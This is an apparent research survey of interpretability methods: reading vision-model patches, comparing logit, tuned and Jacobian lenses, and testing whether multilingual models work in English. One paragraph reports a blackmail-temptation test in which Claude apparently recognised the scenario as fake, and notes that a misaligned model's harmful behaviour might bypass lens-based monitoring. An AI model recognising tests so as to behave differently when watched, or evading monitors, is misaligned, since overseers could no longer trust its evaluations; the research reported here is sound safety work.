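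At layer 16, several models have two groups of patches, one whose best match has a cosine of about 0.15 to 0.2 and another at about 0.35 to 0.4. These low values are some evidence that patches and captions don't share one narrow cone. If they did, even unrelated pairs would have much higher cosines.

In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. By chance, the best match among 2.5 million independent random vectors would typically be about √(2 ln 2,500,000) ≈ 5.4 standard deviations above zero, a cosine of about 0.085. Both groups of patches are above that, though the lower group is not far above it. Real activations aren't spread evenly across directions, so the true chance level is probably higher, and measuring it would require the missing null control.

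Wybitul and colleagues found a problem that such a control can catch. They compared the words "apple" and "orange" with pictures of both fruits and with white noise. In the early and late layers of Gemma 3 4B, each word was closer to pictures of the fruit it named. In the middle layers (around 15 to 22), both words were closer to the noise than to pictures of either fruit. This happened even though the vectors were centred, but it did not happen in a second model, InternVL 3 8B.

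### Patches that match the middle layers

LatentLens searches captions from all eight stored layers at once, so it also shows which layer a patch resembles most. When a patch had just left the projector, its closest vectors mostly came from the middle layers, not the first layers as one might expect. For OLMo with SigLIP, most neighbours of patches at the input came from layer 8. For Qwen2 with SigLIP, the closest layer was always 16, wherever in the model the patch was. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap, and found it in all six off-the-shelf models too.

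The vision encoder combines information from across the picture before the language model receives anything, so each patch already contains information about its context, like a text activation in the middle layers. This would explain why input embeddings make a poor reference for patches even at the language model's input.

Patch activations then change direction little as they pass through the layers. A text token's cosine with its own input vector often drops below 0.4 by layer 4, while a patch's often stays above 0.8 through the middle layers. One reason is that patch vectors are often 10 to 100 times as long as text vectors. Adding a vector of length 1 to an activation of length 100 turns the activation by at most about 0.6 degrees, while adding the same vector at a right angle to an activation of length 1 turns it by 45 degrees.

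Comparisons between layers need some caution because each layer's text activations may have their own common component. If layer 16's common component happened to point towards the patch activations, patches of every kind would match layer 16 regardless of what they showed. The result for Qwen2 with SigLIP is compatible with this explanation.

An experiment that doesn't use nearest neighbours provides better support. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which the patches skip the first layers. When patches entered at layer 4, 5 or 6, the average benchmark score was 52.9 to 53.3, compared with 52.7 for the ordinary model. Entering at layer 10 lowered it to 51.3. The early layers therefore seem to contribute little to processing patches, as one would expect if the patches already resemble mid-layer activations.

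### Other references, other answers

Earlier studies had concluded that image and text representations align later in the model. Neo and colleagues (2025) found with the logit lens that patches decode to the names of the objects they show, mainly from the middle layers on. Wybitul and colleagues object that the logit lens is biased towards late layers because it uses the unembedding matrix, which the model applies at its last step.

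Their own test works in the opposite direction, from a word to a picture. They take the activation for a word at some layer, then adjust the pixels of a grey picture until its patches have a similar activation. They then ask GPT-5, which is not used in the adjustment, what the picture shows. For pictures made from layer 1 activations of Gemma 3 4B, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, half of the activities and 70% of the seasons.

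These figures come from questions that named the category, such as which season the picture shows. A random guess among four seasons is right a quarter of the time. When the question didn't name the category, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals. Some of the pictures also spelled out the word. The results for animals are still good evidence of early alignment, and they don't depend on a list of captions.

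Fan and colleagues show how much the scoring rule matters. They compared patches with the input embeddings by cosine, as Krojer and colleagues did for their 32%, but counted a patch inside an object's bounding box only if the object's annotated label was among the retrieved tokens. About 2% of such patches passed at the input and about 10% after layer 7. The two papers used different models, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But a patch on a bus would pass Krojer and colleagues' test and fail this one if its retrieved tokens included "yellow" but not "bus".

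Contextual reference activations can also come from the model's own answer instead of a fixed collection. *Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues, 2025) had already used this approach in a method called ContextualLens. The method averages the activations of the answer's tokens at a middle layer and finds the image patch with the highest cosine similarity to that average. If even the best patch has a low similarity, the answer may be a hallucination, meaning that nothing in the image supports it.

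They compared this with the logit lens and with the probability the model assigned to its answer. The scores below are mean average precision for Qwen2-VL-7B, where 1 is perfect.

| Type of question | Random | Logit lens | Answer's probability | ContextualLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, such as colour | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
| Comparisons | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |
| Spatial relations | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
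| Counting | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 |

The logit lens is close to random on the first three. Phukan and colleagues explain this with a picture that contains a green jacket. If the model answers that someone's hair is green, the logit lens detects "green" in the picture, so the answer passes. The activation of "green" in the answer also carries information about the hair, so it matches the jacket less well.

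ContextualLens is less suited to counting, because no single patch looks like "two". For one picture, the answers "3" and "2" scored 0.891 and 0.892. On InternLM-XComposer2, the second model in the study, ContextualLens had a smaller advantage over using the answer's probability, and it did worse than that probability on counting, reading text and describing the surroundings.

### Whether the model uses what the patches encode

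In a summary for lay readers, Krojer and colleagues report confirming their hypothesis that a language model can only make sense of images by translating them into meaningful words. Their experiments show that most patches resemble activations of related words, but not that the model depends on this resemblance. One reason to doubt that it does is that the DINOv2 models wrote much worse captions than the others (4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8), even though their patches were about as interpretable.

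In their appendix, Krojer and colleagues tell a reviewer that they don't know whether the readings influence the model's behaviour. They had tried comparing the damage from setting some interpretable patches to zero with the damage from removing uninterpretable ones, but some models behaved strangely and they judged the results too preliminary to publish.

Fan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B. About 30% of its patches had nearly the same vector in every picture, and their nearest tokens were punctuation and fragments of words. Removing all these patches raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other patches lowered it to 50.1. So the patches that looked meaningless from their nearest tokens were also dispensable. This pattern may be limited to older encoders, since the supplement to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*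 reports no such repetitive clusters in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL.

A patch can also matter for reasons its nearest word doesn't reveal. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers swapped the left and right strips of patch vectors between two pictures. The model then named the square on the opposite side. The information about left and right was spread over both the squares and the background patches. Reading one of those background patches as "background" would be correct but would miss what the model was using it for.

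The opposite case, in which a patch encodes something and the model fails to use it, may be common. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura et al., 2026) studied wrong answers to questions about an object's colour, material or shape. Its probe uses the logit lens to rank the right word against its rivals, regardless of which tokens come out on top overall. For a yellow car, it scores each patch on the car by the share of other colour words that rank below "yellow". A simple classifier then combines the scores from all layers.

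The probe scored 0.97 for colour in LLaVA-1.6-7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that uses the probability of the word itself scored 0.79. So researchers can use the unembedding matrix to learn a lot about a patch even when its top five tokens are unreadable, provided that they supply the candidate answers and some labelled examples. The logit lens's score of 24% in Krojer and colleagues' experiments reflects how they read its output as well as the choice of reference.

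With this probe for the attribute and a second one for the object, Veikherman and colleagues estimate that the needed information was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. A probe can be wrong, so they also derive a lower bound. Let *u* be the true share of errors in which the information was present:

1. In the remaining share, 1 − *u*, the information was missing. Let *m* be the rate at which the probe reports nothing in those cases.
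2. The probe's overall rate of reporting nothing, *n*, is then at least (1 − *u*) · *m*.
3. Nobody can measure *m* directly. The researchers add noise to the object in the picture, measure how often the probe now reports nothing, and assume that this rate, *n*′, is no higher than *m*.
4. It follows that *n* ≥ (1 − *u*) · *n*′, and therefore *u* ≥ 1 − *n*/*n*′.

The bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. They depend on the assumption in step 3, which seems reasonable because a noisy object usually still leaves some evidence that the probe can detect.

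Making the model pay more attention to the patches on the object corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found the right answer in the patches, and 12% of the others. This difference is in the predicted direction and links the probe's reading to the model's behaviour. But about three quarters of the errors in the first group remained.

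## One hidden state read through different token lenses

A token lens converts an activation from the middle of a language model into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses all finish by multiplying a vector by the model's unembedding matrix, so they rank the same tokens. They differ in what they do to the activation before that step, which can change the tokens that rank highest. On one prompt, in the same middle layers of the same model, the logit lens returned fragments of words, the tuned lens returned the final answer, and the Jacobian lens returned an intermediate step toward it.

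### Three formulas

Let *h* be the residual stream at one position in a middle layer, let *W* be the unembedding matrix, and let "norm" be the rescaling that the model applies just before *W*. The matrices *A* and *J* and the vector *b* differ from layer to layer.

| Lens | Reading | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | softmax(*W* norm(*h*)) | Every layer uses the same coordinates as the last one |
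| Tuned lens | softmax(*W* norm(*Ah* + *b*)) | The output that usually follows an activation is a good description of it |
| Jacobian lens | softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*)) | An activation's average effect on what the model says, now or later, is a good description of it |

The logit lens has no parameters to fit, and its assumption holds best in a model's late layers, because the layers after them add little. In the tuned lens, *A* and *b* define a correction at each layer, trained to make the lens's output match the model's.

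The Jacobian lens comes from Anthropic, where Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used it to study several Claude models. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final residual vector per small change in one number of *h*. The later layers aren't linear, so the slopes differ between prompts, and the lens uses their average:

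*J* = E[ ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, position *t*) ]

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position *t* in each prompt, and every position *t*′ from *t* onwards. Since *t*′ can come after *t*, a token can score highly if the activation tends to make the model output it several words later. If *J* is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens.

Each row of *WJ* is a direction in the middle layer that corresponds to one token. These directions, called lens vectors, form the reference dictionary that the Jacobian lens compares activations with.

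### Colour, Mars, red

Gurnee and colleagues ran all three lenses on a prompt whose answer is "red". To answer, the model has to work out that the question is about Mars. They number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth.

| Layers | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 38 to 58 | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "red" | "color" |
| From 58 until near the output | "Mars", then "red" | "red" | "Mars", then "red" |

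In the last few layers, all three lenses return the model's next token. Before about layer 38, the logit and Jacobian lenses return noise.

The researchers think the tuned lens is "too good at its job". It is trained to match the model's final output, so it learns to predict from early signals what kind of token the answer will be, and then returns the most likely token of that kind at every layer. On a prompt containing a protein sequence, it returned the next letter of the sequence, while the Jacobian lens returned words that identified the protein.

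A made-up example shows how fitting to the output can cause this. Let *m* be the strength of "Mars" in a middle layer, either 0 or 1. The residual stream carries it to the end unchanged, so "Mars" gets a final score of *m*. A later layer gives "red" a score of 3 if *m* is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. At *m* = 1, the model outputs "red", which scores 3 to 1 for "Mars".

A straight line fitted to the output scores for "red" goes from 0 at *m* = 0 to 3 at *m* = 1. The tuned lens therefore also scores "red" at 3 and "Mars" at 1. The Jacobian lens instead uses the slopes at the points where the model operates. A small change in *m* around 0 or 1 doesn't flip the switch, so the slope is 0 for "red" and 1 for "Mars", and the reading is "Mars". Real layers rarely behave this simply, and the Jacobian lens sometimes returns the answer early.

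The tuned lens also listed "Mars" in some layers, but further down the list. A researcher who printed ten tokens per layer might have found it, but one who printed only the top token would have missed it.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. On all six, the Jacobian lens found these steps most reliably, followed by the logit lens and then the tuned lens. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets, one of which tested two-step factual questions like the one about Mars. The tuned lens found almost nothing on two sets. In both, the next token was a full stop or a line break, which is what a lens that predicts the next token would be expected to return.

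When the researchers scored the lenses on predicting the model's next token, the order reversed, with the tuned lens best and the Jacobian lens worst through most of the model. Both rankings are valid, because the tuned lens is better for studying when the model settles on its answer and the Jacobian lens is better for studying how it got there.

The tuned lens can also predict better than the logit lens without revealing much more about a particular activation. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix *A* was close to the identity, so its advantage came almost entirely from *b*, which is the same for every input.

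### Swapping one concept for another

To find out whether the model uses the lens vectors, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another in the middle of the computation. They put the vectors for the old and new words side by side in a matrix *V* and changed the activation to

*h*′ = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*), with *c* = *V*⁺*h*

where *V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *V*, *c* holds the strengths of the two words in the activation, and σ swaps them. Suppose the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" are the first two coordinate axes, and the activation is (0.9, 0.1, 0.5). The swap turns it into (0.1, 0.9, 0.5) and leaves the rest alone.

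Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8. After the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fits the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps with vectors from the logit or tuned lens worked less often.

Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answers themselves. This suggests that the model first represents the animal and then looks up how many legs it has, rather than that the "spider" vector contains a little of "8" and so changes the answer directly.

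The Jacobian lens is built from effects on the output, so it's not very surprising that its vectors change the output. A harder test uses a concept vector computed without the lens. The researchers recorded the activation just before the model answered a prompt of the form "Tell me about [concept]", and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the resulting vector with a positively weighted sum of 16 lens vectors, called the lens component. It accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance, leaving about 93% in the remainder.

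In the first experiment in the table below, the model had to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it. A swap succeeded if the new item reached the model's top five outputs. The second experiment used 90 two-step questions, and a swap succeeded only if the matching answer ranked first. In that experiment, the lens component used 25 vectors and typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance.

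| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors for the two words | 88% | 60% |
| Lens component of the concept vectors | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that even the remainder has most of its effect through the lens vectors. Later layers can apparently use the remainder to recompute the concept and write it back in the form that the lens detects. When the researchers blocked this, most of the effect disappeared.

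The naming experiment also rescaled every change to the same length. A component with 6.5% of the variance has about √0.065 ≈ 0.25 of the vector's length, while the remainder has about 0.97, so the rescaling boosts the lens component almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The 59% and 5% therefore compare how strongly the model responds to each direction at equal length, not how much each contributes at its natural size.

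A removal experiment gives better evidence about how much this small component matters at its natural size. At every position, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was already likely to output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from almost perfect to near zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely changed.

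### What the other 93% means for a reader

The J-space is the set of activations that a few lens vectors can rebuild with positive weights. The limit is about 25 vectors, since roughly that many were active at once. Across whole activations, the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

Variance measures how much of a vector's length lies in some set of directions, and later layers may respond weakly to long components and strongly to short ones. The 93% figure therefore doesn't mean that the lens misses 93% of the model's information about a concept, but it would be a mistake to treat the remainder as noise.

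An experiment on line lengths shows that a model can use information that does not appear in the Jacobian lens. The researchers gave the model text broken into lines of similar length and asked it to continue. The model broke the new lines at about the right place, which requires some count of the characters, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers instead asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions. The same replacement changed the answer to 65. The results were similar across eleven passages.

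The model used the count in both cases, but the count entered the J-space only when the question was asked. A missing word in a lens reading is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) also found more information in models' activations than the answer required. They showed models a picture and asked a yes/no question, such as whether it contained a blue sphere. Simple classifiers could recover nearly everything else about the scene from the residual stream, including the sphere's material and the colours of other objects. Much of this information was present even in the scores that a tuned lens gave to "yes" and "no" at successive layers.

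A word can also appear in a reading without affecting how the model does its task. Gurnee and colleagues found the name of a passage's language in the readings even when swapping it did not change how the model continued the passage. In another experiment, the prompt mentioned a concept while the model copied an unrelated sentence. The concept still reached the top of the lens's reading on most trials, almost as often as when the prompt told the model to concentrate on it.

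This matters for safety because the researchers want to use the lens to detect reasoning that a model doesn't write down. In a test that tempts Claude to blackmail someone, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, which suggests that the model had recognised the test as artificial. But the researchers caution that watching the J-space may not be enough to catch a misaligned model, since a harmful behaviour that training has made routine might bypass it, as the character count did.

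### Concepts without a token of their own

The Jacobian lens can only return single tokens. In the blackmail test, the Claude vocabulary had no token for "blackmail", so the best available reading was "black". A reader who doesn't already suspect blackmail may mistake this for a colour. On a question whose hidden step was photosynthesis, the lens returned "phot". The lens also returns tokens as an unordered collection, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" can all appear without any indication of how the model relates them.

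Gurnee and colleagues tried to avoid relying on the model's token vocabulary with a method they call a template lens. They chose about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that lead up to each word without using it. To get a word's vector, they averaged the activations at the end of its passages, subtracted the average for the other words, and corrected for directions in which all activations vary a lot. The lens returned "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words, and worked about as well for four-token words as for single-token words.

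The new reference also brought new errors. The template lens sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. A few words ranked near the top for many unrelated texts, and the researchers deleted them from the list.

A lens can name different concepts when the model has a different vocabulary. At Anthropic's invitation, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the Jacobian lens in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens. A single Chinese token can stand for a whole phrase.

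Four of these tokens, including 是什么意思 ("what does it mean"), appeared when Qwen processed sentences with an unclear genre or context. One example was the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,". The sentence looks like ordinary prose until the line break suggests a song or a poem. Soon after the Chinese tokens, "song" or "poem" appeared in the lens. Adding text that clarified the context made the Chinese tokens much rarer.

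When Nanda's team pushed activations away from these tokens, Qwen got worse at identifying what kind of text it was reading. Nanda calls the results preliminary because such a push can also simply damage the model. If the results hold up, the tokens mark the process of working out what a sentence is, which no single English token names. An English-language model might go through the same process without its lens showing a token for it.

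### An outside review and a failed replication

Nanda reproduced the paper's core claims on Qwen and found the swaps on two-step questions persuasive. But for some Qwen prompts, swapping the intermediate concept worked about as well as swapping the answer, so the objection that one vector contains part of the other is unresolved for those prompts.

The review attributes much of the lens's measured advantage to future tokens. Versions of the Jacobian lens that count only the effect on the current token did only a little better than the logit lens at finding intermediate steps. Nanda explains this with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". A model retrieves facts about Jordan, including basketball, as soon as it has processed his name. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word at that point, so the logit lens is unlikely to return it, but the word may well come up later in the text.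 Gurnee and colleagues add that, in the examples they inspected, even the current-token version seems better than the logit lens in earlier layers.

In the review, Nanda expects the lens to produce many false positives, both because averaging Jacobians is a crude way to find directions and because people may read too much into the words. He therefore recommends using the lens to suggest hypotheses and is more doubtful about using it to confirm them. This fits the evidence so far, since the researchers in the swap experiments knew which concept to look for, while someone reading a long list of tokens from an unfamiliar prompt doesn't.

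One attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 failed. The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token, and the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These models have only 124 million and 355 million weights, and the Jacobian lens also does badly on this measure in Claude. In GPT-2 it was also worse at predicting the following five tokens, which is harder to dismiss because the lens is supposed to capture future words. The experiment didn't test whether either lens finds intermediate steps.

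The same attempt shows how a lens can get a good rank score by returning common tokens. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in *J* made the Jacobian lens appear to win at 7 of the 11 layers. But across 60 prompts it returned only nine different top tokens, all generic filler such as commas and spaces.

A lens can score well even if it ignores the activation. Suppose the 100 most common tokens make up half of a text. A lens that always returns the vocabulary in order of frequency would then rank the correct token in the top 100, out of about 50,000, half of the time. Counting how many different tokens a lens returns would expose this, as would scoring its readings against the wrong prompts.

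### When the direction depends on the context

The Jacobian lens applies the same matrix to every activation at a layer. But later layers also attend to the earlier text, so the direction that makes "Guardian" more likely in one sentence may have little effect in another. *Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the direction for a particular activation the token's lexical readout. It is the gradient, with respect to that activation, of the token's output score relative to the average over all tokens.

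They define a token's coherence, κ, as the average cosine between its readouts in different texts, and prove that it limits every lens with fixed directions:

1. Let *b*₁, …, *b*ₘ be the readouts of one token in *m* texts, scaled to length 1, and let *r* be any fixed direction of length 1.
2. The average cosine between *r* and the readouts is the inner product of *r* with their mean, *b̄*.
3. That inner product can't exceed the length of *b̄*, and it reaches this limit when *r* points along *b̄*.
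4. The squared length of *b̄* is the average of all the inner products between pairs of readouts. Each readout paired with itself gives 1, and the other pairs average κ, so the total is 1/*m* + (1 − 1/*m*)κ.
5. As the number of texts grows, this approaches κ. The best possible average cosine is therefore √κ.

If the coherence is 0.09, the limit is √0.09 = 0.30, an angle of about 73 degrees. Suppose each readout has a shared part of length 0.30 and a part of length 0.954 at a right angle to everything in the other texts' readouts. Two readouts then have a cosine of 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. The best fixed direction is the shared one, which has a cosine of 0.30 with each readout, and fitting the lens on more data can't improve on that.

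Gu and colleagues measured limits of 0.30 and 0.35 in the middle layers of two open models, SmolLM3-3B and OLMo3-7B. Halfway through OLMo3-7B, the average angle between a token's lens direction and the readout was 77 degrees for the Jacobian lens and 75 degrees for the logit lens.

An alternative, LexFrame, passes each activation through the model's own remaining layers but restricts what it can receive from other positions. At order 0, the activation receives nothing specific to the text, because LexFrame replaces the real attention output with a typical one. At order 1, it can attend to earlier positions, but these can't exchange information with each other. Each further order allows one more round of exchange. With no restriction, LexFrame is the same as the model, so its reading at every layer is the final output.

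At order 1, LexFrame's directions reached a cosine of 0.97 with the readouts in the middle layers of both models. The table below shows the top token at one position, where OLMo3-7B continued "A review of Boulter's performance in The". The model gave "Guardian" a probability of 29% and "Times" 22%.

| After layer | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | LexFrame, order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | "nto" | "urga" | "Bill" |
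| 12 | "comparison" | A blank line | "Times" |
| 16 | "orem" | "Illustrated" | "Guardian" |
| 20 | "odor" | "Guardian" | "Guardian" |
| 24 | "Guardian" | "Guardian" | "Guardian" |

Averaged over layers, LexFrame of order 1 returned the model's top token 86% of the time in both models, compared with 13–14% for the Jacobian lens.

### Whether averaging is a flaw

Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over contexts to isolate the model's general tendency to express a concept. They argue that the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes this tendency with how the model uses the concept in that prompt. On this view, the lens should remove the context-specific part of a readout, so poor agreement with the next token isn't a failure.

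The two papers also measure different things, since a lexical readout concerns a token's score at the current position, while the Jacobian lens includes effects on later positions. This may partly explain why the Jacobian lens came no closer to the readouts than the logit lens did. In the newspaper example, LexFrame returned the final answer halfway through the model, and the tuned lens missed "Mars" because it did the same. Gu and colleagues left the tuned lens out of their comparison and didn't test whether LexFrame finds intermediate steps, so we can't tell from their results whether LexFrame would return "Mars" or "red".

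Because of the √κ limit, a researcher can't assume that a token's fixed lens vector is the direction the model responds to most in the text at hand. But a shared part with 9% of a readout's squared length could still be a format that many later layers use, and the swap experiments in Claude suggest that something like this exists.

The mismatch makes steering less reliable and less precise in the same two open models. Gu and colleagues pushed activations along different directions to make the second most likely token overtake the most likely one. This worked for 78–79% of predictions with the Jacobian lens's fixed directions and 92–94% with LexFrame's readouts. Steering with the Jacobian lens also changed the probabilities of other tokens more.

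Even the correct readout gives only the slope of a token's score, not the amount of a concept in the activation. In both models, the inner product between an activation and its readout had almost no correlation with the token's actual score (0.10 and 0.02). So a direction that works well for changing the score of "Guardian" may be a poor measure of how strongly "Guardian" is already present.

### Vectors that steer but read as nonsense

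Function vectors separate steering from reading even further. A function vector is a direction that makes a model carry out a task, such as naming a country's capital. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) builds one by taking the average activation at the end of prompts with worked examples of the task and subtracting the average for prompts without examples. Adding the result to an activation in a new prompt should make the model do the task.

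On Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector for capitals produced the right answer 88% of the time. When the logit lens was applied to the same model's activations without the vector, the correct token was in the top ten for at most 5.6% of the prompts at any layer. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models, and in 10 of the 72 combinations, steering worked more than 10% of the time while the logit lens found the answer less than 10% of the time.

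Passing the vectors themselves through the unembedding matrix was no more informative. Nadaf got tokens such as "deo", "aber" and "oman", even for tasks where steering worked over 90% of the time. The proposed explanation is that the vectors encode an instruction, such as "give the capital", rather than the answer, and that the remaining layers carry out the instruction.

A simplified tuned lens, which can only rescale and shift each coordinate, did little to recover the missing answers. A small nonlinear network recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases.

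Nadaf also trained a control network on the same activations with shuffled answers. When naming an object's colour, the real network had the right word in its top ten 82–88% of the time, but the control did at least as well. A network can list all the common colours without using the activation because there are so few of them, just as a lens can score well by returning commas.

The scoring probably explains part of the gap between steering and reading. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while reading counted only if the lens ranked the answer's first token in its top ten at a single position. At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's output, yet even with the capital vector added, it had the right token in its top ten at most 7.8% of the time. That figure should have been far higher if the model had been about to name the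 capital. The model may often have produced another token first, such as "the" or a space.

The nonsense readings of the vectors depend on the lens, not on this scoring. Nadaf didn't try the Jacobian lens, which might detect an instruction through its effect on later words. However, the vectors worked best at around layers 2 to 8 in models with 32 or 42 layers, and the Jacobian lens returned mostly noise at comparable depths in Claude.

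## Whether a multilingual model computes in English

Researchers have used token lenses to study which language a model works in, as well as which concepts it works with. A model trained mostly on English text can often answer questions in Chinese. One explanation is that it works out the answer in English and translates it near the end, which could give its answers an English slant in every language. This idea became popular largely because English words appear in middle-layer readings, but those words depend partly on the reference dictionary.

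### English words in Llama 2

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2, a family of models whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They needed prompts whose next token was obvious and clearly belonged to one language. In their translation task, the prompt lists four foreign words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word, such as the French "fleur", which the model has to translate as 花 ("flower"). In two other tasks, the model repeats a Chinese word or fills a gap in a Chinese sentence. All 139 Chinese words were single tokens with single-token English translations, so the researchers could use the logit lens to compare the two tokens' probabilities at every layer.

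In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither token had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English token's probability rose sharply around the middle and then declined, and the Chinese token overtook it towards the end. This happened in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. When the model only had to repeat a word, the Chinese token rose alongside the English one, but for German, French and Russian words the English token still rose first. The researchers suspect that the vocabulary explains this difference, since only 13% of the Russian words and about half of the German and French ones were single tokens.

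They avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to reproduce the model's final output. If that output is Chinese, the lens could hide an English intermediate step, much as it showed "red" instead of "Mars".

Wendler and colleagues also measured how far Llama 2's activations point towards the vocabulary, using the average squared cosine between an activation and every token's output vector. On a scale where a typical token vector scores 100%, activations in the largest model scored about 20% until layer 70 of 80, then rose to 30% as Chinese became more probable than English. Much of each activation therefore lay in directions that barely affect the token scores. The researchers suggest that the middle layers work in a "concept space", where the vector for a concept lies closer to the English word for it than to the Chinese one. On this view, an activation decodes as "flower" because that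 is the nearest word to the concept, so they don't conclude that the model translates everything into English.

### Longer vectors for English tokens

An English token can also rank first without being closer in direction to the activation. The logit lens ranks tokens by inner product, which favours longer vectors, as in the toy example with "bank" and "river". English tokens might have longer vectors because they are common in the training text. Wendler and colleagues report an average vector length of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 0.23 for the largest Llama 2, but they don't split these figures by language.

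Even a modest difference in vector length could matter. Suppose the vector for "flower" has a length of 1.75 and the vector for 花 has a length of 1.29, one standard deviation above and below the average. The model rescales its activations to a length of about 90 before the last step. If both vectors have a cosine of 0.1 with the activation, the tokens' scores are 90 × 1.75 × 0.1 = 15.75 and 90 × 1.29 × 0.1 = 11.61. Softmax then makes "flower" about *e*^4.14 ≈ 63 times as likely as 花, even though the activation is equally close to both in direction.

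The lengths of the token vectors are the same at every layer, so they can't explain why the reading switches from English to Chinese, which requires a change in the activation's direction. But the lengths could make a language-neutral activation look English in the layers before the switch. Comparing the average lengths of the English and Chinese token vectors would show whether this is a serious problem.

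### Models with other training data

If English words appear because of the training data, models trained on a different mix of languages should produce different readings. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 with two Japanese models of the same size. Swallow is Llama 2 trained further on text that was 90% Japanese, and LLM-jp was trained from the start on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

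On Japanese tasks, the logit lens returned English in Llama 2's middle layers and a mixture of English and Japanese in Swallow's. In LLM-jp, English almost disappeared when the model repeated words or filled gaps. LLM-jp's intermediate layers also varied with the output language, with Japanese more likely than English when the answer was in Chinese and English more likely when it was in French.

The training data probably explains much of this, but the reference dictionaries also differ. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, Swallow's has 43,176 and LLM-jp's has 96,867. Zhong and colleagues handled longer words by multiplying the probabilities of their successive tokens, but this doesn't make the vocabularies equivalent.

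They also tracked only English, Japanese, French and Chinese, so they could have missed other languages. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), logit-lens readings of a model trained to reason in Japanese were mostly Japanese from the early layers, while those of Qwen-3 contained many Chinese tokens. A comparison of English with Japanese alone would have missed the Chinese tokens.

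In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied whole sentences rather than single words. They had each of four models write 720 sentences and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the logit lens. In Mandarin, the equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which had the most multilingual training of the four.

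Nouns and verbs went through English more often than grammatical words did. When Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the readings contained English words for "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun), but not for "du". The method may explain part of this difference, because "du" usually means "of the" and so has no single English word to look for. Schut and colleagues conclude that models make key decisions in a space closest to English, a stronger claim than Wendler and colleagues made.

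### Three probes, three answers

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares three ways of identifying a language from the same activations: the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a method that doesn't use the vocabulary, so the lengths of the token vectors can't affect it. At each layer, this third method fits a cloud of activations for each candidate language, using examples in that language, and then calculates which cloud a new activation probably belongs to.

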